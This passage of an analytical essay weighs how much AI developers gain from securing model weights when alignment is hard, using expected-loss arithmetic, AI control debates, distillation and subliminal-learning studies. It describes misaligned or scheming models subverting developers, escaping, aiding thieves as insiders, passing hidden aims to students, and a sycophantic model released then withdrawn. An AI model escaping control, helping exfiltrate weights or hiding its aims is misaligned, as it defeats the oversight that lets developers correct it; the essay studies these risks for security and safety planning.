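An analyst who replaced the forest's uncertain value with its average would miss the 25. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, says that generations of analysts, including himself, have made this mistake. He also proves that option value is never negative. Intuitively, someone who learns more before choosing can always ignore the information and do what they would have done anyway. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

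Economists have since argued about how widely the result applies. The original version covers all-or-nothing choices, and some later papers found exceptions when people can choose how much to invest irreversibly. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that genuine exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. Theft is close to all-or-nothing anyway, because a thief either ends up with a working model or doesn't. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that people commit themselves less when they expect more information.

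Option value helps a developer work out what a theft of its weights would take away, and therefore how much to pay to prevent it. The advice to wait doesn't help, because the developer doesn't choose to have its weights stolen. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning about option value to regulation, arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep options open.

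### A technology that society might not be able to take back

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their economic model, each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. When the damage would exceed what the technology produces, a sector should adopt it only if:

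gain from using it now > yearly risk of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck with it

If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. The case for caution therefore comes entirely from the possibility that some sectors could not switch back.

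The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. The example assumes that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and that half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, the best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and take about 40 years to reach the rest.

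If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology should be adopted more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay matters relatively little. If the same holds for AI models, losing the chance to correct the most capable ones would do the most harm.

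The comparison with theft is limited. Acemoglu and Lensman are thinking mainly of misuse, and they warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Custody also lets a developer withdraw a model after wide release, an option that the planner in their model lacks. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people and withdrew it within days. A developer that keeps its weights secure can use a model widely while it learns whether the model is safe, so it has less need to limit that use.

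### What a theft adds to the expected loss

A common way to value a security measure is to multiply the harm from a breach by how much the measure reduces the chance of one. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes this expected-loss approach as standard practice in security economics. The best-known version is the Gordon–Loeb model, which, as *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains, treats the harm from a successful breach as a single sum. For stolen weights, that sum should include the lost chance of correction. It depends on four quantities:

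- *m* is the chance that the model is misaligned.
- *d* is the chance that the developer would find and fix the fault in time if it held every copy.
- *M* is the harm if nobody ever fixes the fault.
- *T* is the other harm from theft, such as misuse or a rival catching up.

Assume for now that theft always rules out correction. If nobody steals the model, the expected harm is *m* × (1 − *d*) × *M*, because the fault does damage only when the developer fails to fix it. If somebody does steal it, the expected harm is *m* × *M* + *T*. Theft therefore adds:

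*m* × *d* × *M* + *T*

An analyst who ignored the chance of correction would count *m* × *M* whether or not the model was stolen, and would put the harm from the theft at *T* alone. The analyst would miss the option value, which is the first term, *m* × *d* × *M*.

The table works this out for three levels of difficulty, with *M* = 100 and *T* = 10. All the inputs are invented.

| | Easy | Hard | Nearly impossible |
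|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment (*m*) | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Chance the developer fixes it (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected harm without theft | 0.5 | 30 | 90.25 |
| Expected harm with theft | 15 | 70 | 105 |
| Added by theft | 14.5 | 40 | 14.75 |
| Value of cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% | 5.8 | 16 | 5.9 |

On these numbers, the same improvement in security is worth about 2.8 times as much in the hard case as in the easy one. This ratio doesn't depend on the theft rates, as long as security reduces them by the same amount in both cases.

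The developer shouldn't necessarily spend 2.8 times as much, because in the Gordon–Loeb model each extra unit of spending reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. Suppose that spending *z*, in the same units as the harm, reduces the chance of theft from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (1 + *z*). The total of spending and expected loss from theft is then lowest when the developer spends about 1.7 in the easy case and 3.5 in the hard one. So the developer should spend roughly twice as much in the hard case, which would lower the chance of theft from 19% to 11%.

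The option value depends heavily on *M*. It exceeds *T* once *M* is more than 3.3 times *T* in the hard case, or more than 22 times *T* in the easy case. Someone who thinks a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe far worse than any misuse would therefore want strong security even if alignment is probably easy. Risk aversion also strengthens the case for security, which is why *The Security Cost of Intelligence* treats expected loss as a lower bound for organisations with ordinary attitudes to risk.

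Invented numbers can make one policy look better than another for no good reason. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the economics of whether to publish weights in more detail, with a separate cost for copies that nobody can recall. Each of the four release policies it compares is best for some inputs, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of inputs allowed. The formula here is simpler, so it is better for seeing which quantities matter than for setting a budget.

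### Why the value peaks between easy and impossible

Harder alignment raises the option value by making misalignment more likely (a higher *m*), but lowers it by making the developer less likely to fix the fault (a lower *d*). Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, with *m* equal to the difficulty and *d* equal to one minus the difficulty. With *M* = 100, the option value is 9 at a difficulty of 0.1, 25 at 0.5 and 9 again at 0.9.

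The peak needn't be exactly in the middle. It would come closer to the hard end if developers stayed good at fixing faults until alignment became quite hard. But if misalignment never happens at the easy end and developers never fix it at the hard end, the option value is zero at both ends and must peak somewhere between them. The forest case is similar, since delay gains nothing if ignorance cannot be resolved, as the OECD says.

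The nearly impossible case is still by far the most dangerous of the three, with an expected harm of 90.25 even if nobody steals the model. Theft adds little to this because the developer's own copy would probably do the damage anyway. In this case, persuading the developer not to run the model would reduce expected harm more than security would.

This depends on what counts as fixing the fault. If it means retraining the model until it is safe, *d* should be close to zero when alignment is nearly impossible. But a developer that found the fault could switch the model off for good, which would prevent the harm without solving alignment. If there were a 40% chance that it would do this in time, theft would add 0.95 × 0.4 × 100 + 10 = 48. Theft adds more than in the hard case whenever *d* is above about 0.32.

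So when alignment is nearly impossible, the value of security falls only if the developer would miss the danger or carry on despite it. A developer that knew the chance of misalignment was 95% would probably not run the model, but, as Anthropic warned in its essay, a developer in a pessimistic scenario might think it was in an optimistic one. A developer racing its rivals might also judge the evidence of danger too weak to justify stopping.

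The formula also assumes that a misaligned model does the same harm whether one copy stays uncorrected or several do. If a second uncorrected copy raised the harm from 100 to 110, theft would add another 0.05 in the easy case, 3 in the hard case and about 9 in the nearly impossible one, because the extra harm occurs only when the developer also fails to fix its own copy. The hard case would still be highest, at 43, but the nearly impossible case would rise to about 23.8.

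The formula also implies that better methods for finding and fixing faults are worth more when the weights are secure, because a developer can use them only on copies it holds. In the hard case, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the expected harm by 3 if the chance of theft is 50%, and by 5.4 if it is 10%. Research that prevents misalignment, by contrast, lowers *m*, so it also reduces the expected harm from stolen copies and makes security less urgent.

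A developer usually won't know which of the three cases it is in. If it thinks they are equally likely, it should calculate the loss in each case and average the results, which gives about 23. Averaging *m* and *d* first and putting those averages into the formula gives about 36, which is far too high because it ignores that harder alignment makes misalignment more likely and correction less likely.

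### What if a theft doesn't always rule out correction?

Some stolen copies would get corrected after all, whether by the thief or by a government that cut the power to the thief's machines. Let *r* be the chance that someone corrects the stolen copy in time, in a case where the developer would have corrected its own. The added loss is then:

*m* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *M* + *T*

| Chance of correcting the stolen copy (*r*) | Easy | Hard | Nearly impossible |
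|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in every case | 14.5 | 40 | 14.75 |
| 0.5 in every case | 12.25 | 25 | 12.4 |
| 0.875 in every case | 10.6 | 13.75 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 if easy, 0.3 if hard, 0 if nearly impossible | 10.45 | 31 | 14.75 |

The third row is for readers who accept only the strong claim, that nobody could correct the copy. Once the model is misaligned, three more things have to go wrong for that claim to hold. If each has a 50% chance, correction is impossible one time in eight. Security is still worth the most in the hard case, but only about 30% more than in the easy one.

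That row probably underestimates the problem, because a thief who could correct the model might never try. But a thief who ran the model on only a few isolated machines might do much less than the full harm *M*, which has the same effect on the sum as a higher *r*.

The pattern in the last row seems the most realistic, though its numbers are no better founded than the others. If alignment is easy, known methods work and the thief can probably use them too. If it is hard, the thief is likely to do worse than the developer without the developer's logs, staff and earlier versions of the model. From the first row to the last, the difference in the value of security between the hard and easy cases falls from 25.5 to 20.55, but security in the last row is worth almost three times as much in the hard case as in the easy one.

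### When the easy case needs more security

*T* has the same value in all these comparisons. But an aligned model may be more useful to a thief, so *T* could be larger when alignment is easy. Theft adds 4.5 + *T* in the easy case and 30 + *T* in the hard case, so the ranking reverses if *T* is more than 25.5 higher in the easy case. If *T* stays at 10 in the hard case, it would have to exceed 35.5 in the easy case.

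Whether that is a lot depends on *M*, which is 100 only by assumption. If a thief could use an aligned model to win a war, *T* might be as large as *M*. A higher *r* also makes a reversal easier. If half the stolen copies were corrected, a difference of 12.75 would be enough, and at *r* = 0.875, about 3.2 would be enough.

*T* also depends on what else the thief could get. It is smaller if the theft only saves the thief a year of work than if it gives the thief something it could never have had otherwise. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to similar abilities. As a baseline, he assumes that a sophisticated adversary would take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, by building one, stealing one or downloading a rival's. At that rate, the adversary has about a 15% chance of still having no substitute after two years.

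High running costs can also reduce *T*. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead make models use 100 times as much computing when they answer. A thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for this computing. If the thief used the model as widely as today's leading ones, the computing would cost much more than the training.

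Both arguments apply less well to the option value. A thief might abandon the faulty model for a better one, but copies of a publicly leaked model would remain available. High running costs would limit how much a misaligned model could do, though a state might pay them for a few important tasks, such as military planning, where a hidden fault could be especially harmful.

### How low could the chance of theft go?

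Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% would be a very large improvement if the likely thief were a major state. People who discuss AI security on online forums sometimes call for "state-proof" protection, which one of them defines as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. That person says this corresponds roughly to RAND's SL5. The attack RAND considers at that level is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

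Even state-proof security would therefore leave a 10–20% chance of theft over two years against an attacker that is certain to try. The 10% in the table is the overall chance of theft, which also accounts for the possibility that nobody tries. If there is a 60% chance that a state makes a top-priority attempt, and we ignore all other attackers, then lowering the overall chance from 50% to 10% means lowering the state's chance of success from 83% to 17%, which just about meets the forum definition.

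It is doubtful that any developer could do this soon. In the same discussion, a contributor with experience of formal security work said that no measures could give a file in use an 80% chance of staying safe for two years if stealing it were among a state's very highest priorities. He doubted it was possible even if the theft were a top priority only for the state's spies. He also thought that no company would accept the isolation that RAND recommends. The speaker in *Security* says that developers are not on track to have the option of SL5, and mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt from May 2026 to turn that level into detailed requirements, says that SL5 should be security that "could plausibly thwart" such attacks, which is hard to convert into a percentage.

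If better security reduced the chance of theft only from 50% to 35%, it would be worth 2.2 in the easy case and 6 in the hard one. The ratio would be the same as before, but the smaller benefit might no longer cover the cost.

The developer also doesn't need to protect a faulty model forever. If it fixes the fault before the theft, the thief gets the repaired version, unless the thief takes an old checkpoint. Suppose the developer would need six months to fix the fault, and the risk of theft is spread evenly over two years. A two-year risk of 50% means a 16% chance of theft in the first six months, and a two-year risk of 10% means 2.6%. In the hard case, the improvement in security is then worth about 8 instead of 16, because half the original value came from preventing thefts that would no longer matter for correction. A developer that finds faults faster can therefore rely less on security,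 because it needs to keep the weights safe for less time.

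## When is the case for extra security in hard-alignment worlds weak?

On the invented numbers above, the same improvement in security is worth almost three times as much when alignment is hard as when it is easy. Security might be worth less than it looks in both cases, so that developers should spend less on it but the comparison still holds. The comparison could also be wrong, either because theft is worse than it looks in the easy case or because security does less good in the hard one.

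### What a thief could do with an obedient model

A thief would presumably prefer a well-aligned model, which reliably does what its holder asks, to one that might secretly be working against the thief. Anyone who worries mainly about misuse may therefore want the tightest security when alignment is easy.

Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about a related point under *In which worlds would AI Control prevent significant harm?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Dan Braun. AI control is a set of measures for getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its developer, such as monitoring what it does and limiting what it can reach. Braun expects models that scheme like this to be very capable, so the best-equipped intelligence agencies will go to great lengths to steal them. Companies aren't on track to stop those agencies in the next few years, and a thief gets the weights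 without the monitoring. He concluded that control will be useful in the coming years only if at least one of these is true:

- Models that scheme are too weak to be a top target for such agencies.
- Only developers that can stop those agencies build such models, which rules out today's companies for at least several years.
- The research pays off later, once developers with better security can use it.
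- The stolen copy alone does less harm than it would if the developer's own copy had broken out too. (Braun thinks this much less convincing for models that could threaten human existence.)
- The thief also uses adequate control measures, and doesn't misuse the model.

After reading the comments, Braun extended the argument to any approach that needs careful work while the model is running, including interpretability-based monitoring.

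A developer might conclude that it should align the model so that every copy of the weights is safe. Two commenters thought this would not be enough. One, probably the Zach whom Braun thanks in the post, wrote that "safety-by-alignment kinda requires good security too". The other pointed out that the theft of an aligned model could lead straight to a war fought with AI. The developer might also respond to the new competition by building more powerful models that were less likely to be aligned.

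If so, a theft could turn an easy-alignment world into a harder one, since methods that work on today's model may fail on a more powerful one built in a hurry. But the theft of a misaligned model would lead to the same competition if the thief found the model useful, as they probably would. OpenAI's research model had serious faults and could still break into another company's systems, an ability that many thieves would pay for. A model with hidden aims might also work well for years, because it has reason to avoid suspicion. An aligned model is probably worth more to a thief, but it isn't obvious that the difference is large enough to reverse the ranking. Even if it were, that would be a reason to protect aligned models better, not to protect misaligned ones less.

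Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that security is hugely important, plausibly more so than technical safety work done in advance, though harder to make progress on. But he thought control could still be useful after a theft, or even after someone had put a misaligned model on a public file-sharing network. The developer would still have its own copies, and would want to get honest work from them, for example on security or alignment, and to stop them gaining power inside the company.

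In Greenblatt's example, China has stolen the model and is using it heavily. China and the developer agree to slow down and to keep the model from escaping from either of them. China doesn't have to control the model well in other respects, and even delaying an escape helps. The developer uses the time, and a great deal of AI labour, to look for a more reliable way to align models that takes fewer resources, or to build the case for stronger coordination. Greenblatt calls the situation dismal, but doesn't think the theft of a powerful model is obviously fatal. If control takes few resources and AI progress is slow enough, he adds, the developer might finish the most important work before its rivals can train much more powerful models.

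If Greenblatt is right, an uncorrected copy does less harm, which lowers the value of security only where the model is misaligned. How much it lowers that value depends on whether control works and whether rivals act on their shared interest in containing the model. Braun replied that he had probably underestimated how much control a developer needs to get useful work from a scheming model. He hoped that thieves would find they needed that much control too, and would at least keep the model contained, but he didn't want to rely on this too much.

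### What a few months' delay is worth

Theft does less additional harm if someone is about to publish an equally good model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about four months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. The developers of closed models are also close to one another in capability. Soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models.

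Suppose a stolen model would be dangerous for two years, until defenders caught up with it. If someone publishes an equally dangerous model four months after the theft, the theft adds only four months of danger, or about 17% of the total. If the lag is seven months, it adds about 29%.

For misuse, this reasoning applies however hard alignment is, because criminals can use an open-weight model at least as easily as a stolen one. For misalignment, it applies only if the published model is also misaligned, which is likely when alignment is hard and unlikely when it is easy. A short lag therefore reduces the value of security whether alignment is easy or hard, and it also reduces the extra value security has when alignment is hard, because protecting one company's weights achieves little if other developers are about to publish models with equally dangerous faults.

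The published lags may be too short for this purpose. Researchers usually measure them from a closed model's release, but thieves may prefer unreleased models. Some rivals may also keep up by stealing. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt says that if transformative AI arrives soon, he expects American companies to have inadequate security and China to steal their models and methods. He thinks the United States would do the same to a Chinese company that was ahead and kept its weights secret. If he is right, it would be circular to argue that a company needn't protect its weights because its rivals will catch up anyway.

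When alignment is hard, security is useful if it pushes a rival to build a model instead of stealing one, even if the rival ends up with the same capabilities at the same time. A rival that trains its own model has the base model, the logs, the earlier checkpoints and staff who know how they made it. If the model turns out to be misaligned, the rival can do most of what OpenAI did with its faulty models, while a thief has much less to work with. Security loses this benefit if the rival publishes the weights of the model it built.

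Delaying a theft helps only to the extent that people use the time to find and correct the model's misalignment. Four months would have been long enough for both of OpenAI's documented corrections, but a well-hidden aim could take much longer to find.

Over a longer period, the value of a delay depends more on governments. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), Braun considers what would happen if a company with perfect security soon built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He expects several other Western and perhaps Chinese groups to build it within a year. Barring a devastating war, he thinks only strong intervention by the US government would then keep it from reaching many parties. If nobody uses that year to prevent the spread, perfect security at the leading company mostly postpones the problem.

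### Does distillation copy the fault?

A rival may also be able to copy a model's abilities without touching the weights, by training its own model on the first model's answers. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that six China-based firms had used this method, called distillation, on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a model's answers are enough to copy it, protecting the weights may seem pointless.

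Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests, even if it was partly distilled from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone prove. He expects some attackers to want the weights anyway, for instance when the choice of base model matters a lot. But his example is from early 2025, and six firms have run large distillation campaigns, presumably because they gain something from them.

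If the original model is misaligned, it also matters whether the copy inherits the misalignment. A copy trained on the original's answers picks up habits that are visible in them, so if the original flatters people, the copy probably will too. An aim that never shows in the answers would seem much harder to pass on, but experiments have found that it can be.

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the lists. The student developed a preference for owls too. In another version, they made the teacher misaligned by training it to write insecure code. They also deleted numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave some misaligned answers.

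This worked when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally failed when they started from different ones. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the student has the weights the teacher started with, and that the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount Δ. Let *J* describe how much each output shifts when each weight changes, for whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is:

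Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change and will usually move it towards that change. This is true even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. It isn't guaranteed for a student with a different base model, because Δ describes a change to another network's weights.

Real training takes many steps, and later work suggests the effect is fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported in September 2025 that it depended mostly on a small number of tokens, those where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

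A rival that distills Claude or GPT into its own base model is therefore unlikely to inherit a hidden aim in this way, though it may copy bad habits that show in the answers. An exception would be a rival that had already stolen one version of a model and distilled a later version into it, because both versions might come from the same base. A thief who takes the weights certainly gets the hidden aim. Distillation weakens the case for security mainly by spreading useful abilities, which it does whether or not alignment is hard, and it does much less to weaken the part of the case that rests on a fault nobody can correct.

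### Could better security make repair less likely?

Better security might make countries race harder. If the loser of an AI race can steal the winner's weights, winning brings only a short lead and losing does less lasting damage. If a lead is worth having only while the weights stay secret, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% raises the expected advantage of winning by 80%, from half its full value to nine-tenths. Both sides then have more reason to hurry, and a hurried developer is more likely to build a misaligned model and less likely to notice that it is misaligned.

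Strict security can also slow down safety research. Braun thinks it may slow safety research even more than capabilities work, because the most promising safety research needs wide access to the most powerful models. Researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments or using some tools. They might not be able to take large amounts of data out of the secure system, which would be especially limiting for interpretability. They would also have fewer colleagues to talk to and less help from the newest models. Braun still wants companies to accept these drawbacks, which he considers small next to the harm their technology might do.

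Both effects matter most when alignment is hard, because a developer then most needs time and good research. But on the numbers from the last section, they would have to be large to cancel the benefit of extra security. In the hard case, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 10% lowers the total expected harm from 50 to 34. The harm would return to 50 only if the developer's chance of fixing the fault in time fell from 50% to about 20%. In the easy case, misalignment is so unlikely that extra security would lower expected harm even if that chance fell to zero.

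It isn't clear that better security would increase racing overall. Greenblatt argues that poor security makes it difficult to make any large sacrifice for safety, including slowing down. A company that pauses while a thief keeps working with its stolen model loses its lead, so it may need an agreement with its rivals, or aggressive government action, before it is willing to pause. Good security lets the leading company be more careful, though it may choose not to be.

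If theft made winning much less attractive, investors should be nervous. In the forum post *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan wonders why they aren't. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI, although Jordan thought governments, and possibly rival companies or criminals, would steal the result and probably wipe out the return. Jordan also suggests that when security is obviously poor, companies may decide not to create dangerous capabilities because they can see that others will misuse them. But companies have kept building models that are increasingly good at hacking. Since poor security doesn't seem to have deterred investors or developers much, fixing it might not speed them up much either. Governments could respond more strongly, because they may care more about staying ahead of a rival than about financial returns.

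### When the model works for the company that guards it

A misaligned model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer already has access that an outside attacker would have to work to get. Braun describes such a model as a powerful insider with its own motive to cause havoc. It might try to escape or help a human thief. As models improve, companies are likely to give them more of this work, so the same spending on security may buy less protection when alignment is hard.

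Companies already find it difficult to prevent theft by human insiders. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for changing its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't so sure, because outsiders didn't know what share of employees had such access. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but a model that helps run training would have much the same access as those employees.

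This objection applies only where the model may be misaligned, and it could reverse the ranking if strong enough. On the last section's numbers, a theft adds 40 to the expected harm in the hard case and 14.5 in the easy one. Extra security is therefore still worth more in the hard case if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 36% as much as it does in the easy case. For example, security that cut the chance by 40 percentage points in the easy case would have to cut it by about 15 points in the hard case to be worth the same.

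Some protections are more likely to meet that test than others. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building works the same way whoever is moving it. Software that a company's own AI writes and maintains may be only as trustworthy as that AI. One commenter under Braun's post hopes that AI labour will make computer security good enough to stop even states, partly by producing formal proofs that critical software is sound. Such proofs could be useful even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote them, because a simple program can check them, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

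A company can also watch a model much more closely than it could decently watch its staff. It can record everything the model does and read the reasoning it writes, although OpenAI's experience shows that this helps only if somebody acts on the warnings. AI control can therefore help prevent the theft, a use that Braun's argument about stolen copies leaves out.

Aligned models carry security risks too. Braun argues that an aligned model may be easier for an outside adversary to tamper with, because its developer would probably put fewer controls around it.

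### Can anyone protect the weights?

Extra security is worth adding only if it makes theft substantially less likely. Brundage calls someone a "security doomer" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. If security doomers are right, extra security is worth little whether or not alignment is hard.

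Brundage takes their view seriously. A company acting alone could not accept measures that slowed it by, say, 50%, or drove its researchers to a competitor. American companies also depend on too many foreign staff to require a security clearance for everyone.

He thinks the best response is to concentrate on the weights. Staff can easily carry algorithmic secrets out in their heads, but the weights are far too large for that, and almost nobody, even among a company's researchers, needs to handle them directly. A company can let people use a model, and sometimes even fine-tune it, while making it very hard to move the weights out of the data centre. In the data centre Brundage imagines, several parties have to approve any transfer of the weights, equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only expected kinds of data, and nobody gets near the chips without others watching.

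He also points out that security sometimes succeeds. Terrorists have never destroyed a city with a stolen nuclear weapon. The organisations at the top of the internet's certificate system, which lets browsers check that a website is genuine, routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief. These comparisons are encouraging, but they make protecting a model look easier than it is. A nuclear weapon spends nearly all its life in storage, and a private key is small enough to keep inside one guarded device, whereas a popular model has to run on many chips all day. Brundage replies that nuclear weapons must be available whenever planners need them. That is true, but a weapon kept ready for use is still easier to guard than a model in constant use.

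Some of the technology Brundage wants wasn't ready when he wrote. Secure chips, for example, could not yet handle the weights of a large commercial model, and engineers had not tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. He wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for research on this technology and for openly published designs for secure access, so that each company doesn't have to solve the same problems alone.

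Braun was less hopeful in January 2025, when he thought the leading companies were at least several years away from even a minimal version of SL5. One difficulty is that a company that replaces outside software with its own may introduce flaws that wider use would have exposed. Companies did start from very little. Jeffrey Ladish recalls in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that in 2022 Anthropic's entire security team was him and a colleague, both part-time.

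Brundage argues in *Why Security Comes First* that security is even more urgent than safety research. Secure chips and data centres take longer to build than the next model, whereas a reasonably safe model can help researchers make its successor safer. But in a hard-alignment world, developers may not have a reasonably safe model to start from, so safety research can't wait either. Brundage also notes that a company pays most of the cost of security, while a theft it never discovers may harm the country or the whole world. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on security whether or not alignment is hard.

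Imperfect security is still useful. Brundage wants to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. Braun sees value even in security that the strongest states can defeat, because those states don't want terrorists to have AGI and would, he hopes, guard a stolen copy against their own adversaries. Keeping everyone else out limits the number of holders. That reduces misuse in every world, but it matters more when the model is misaligned, because somebody would have to persuade every holder to switch it off.
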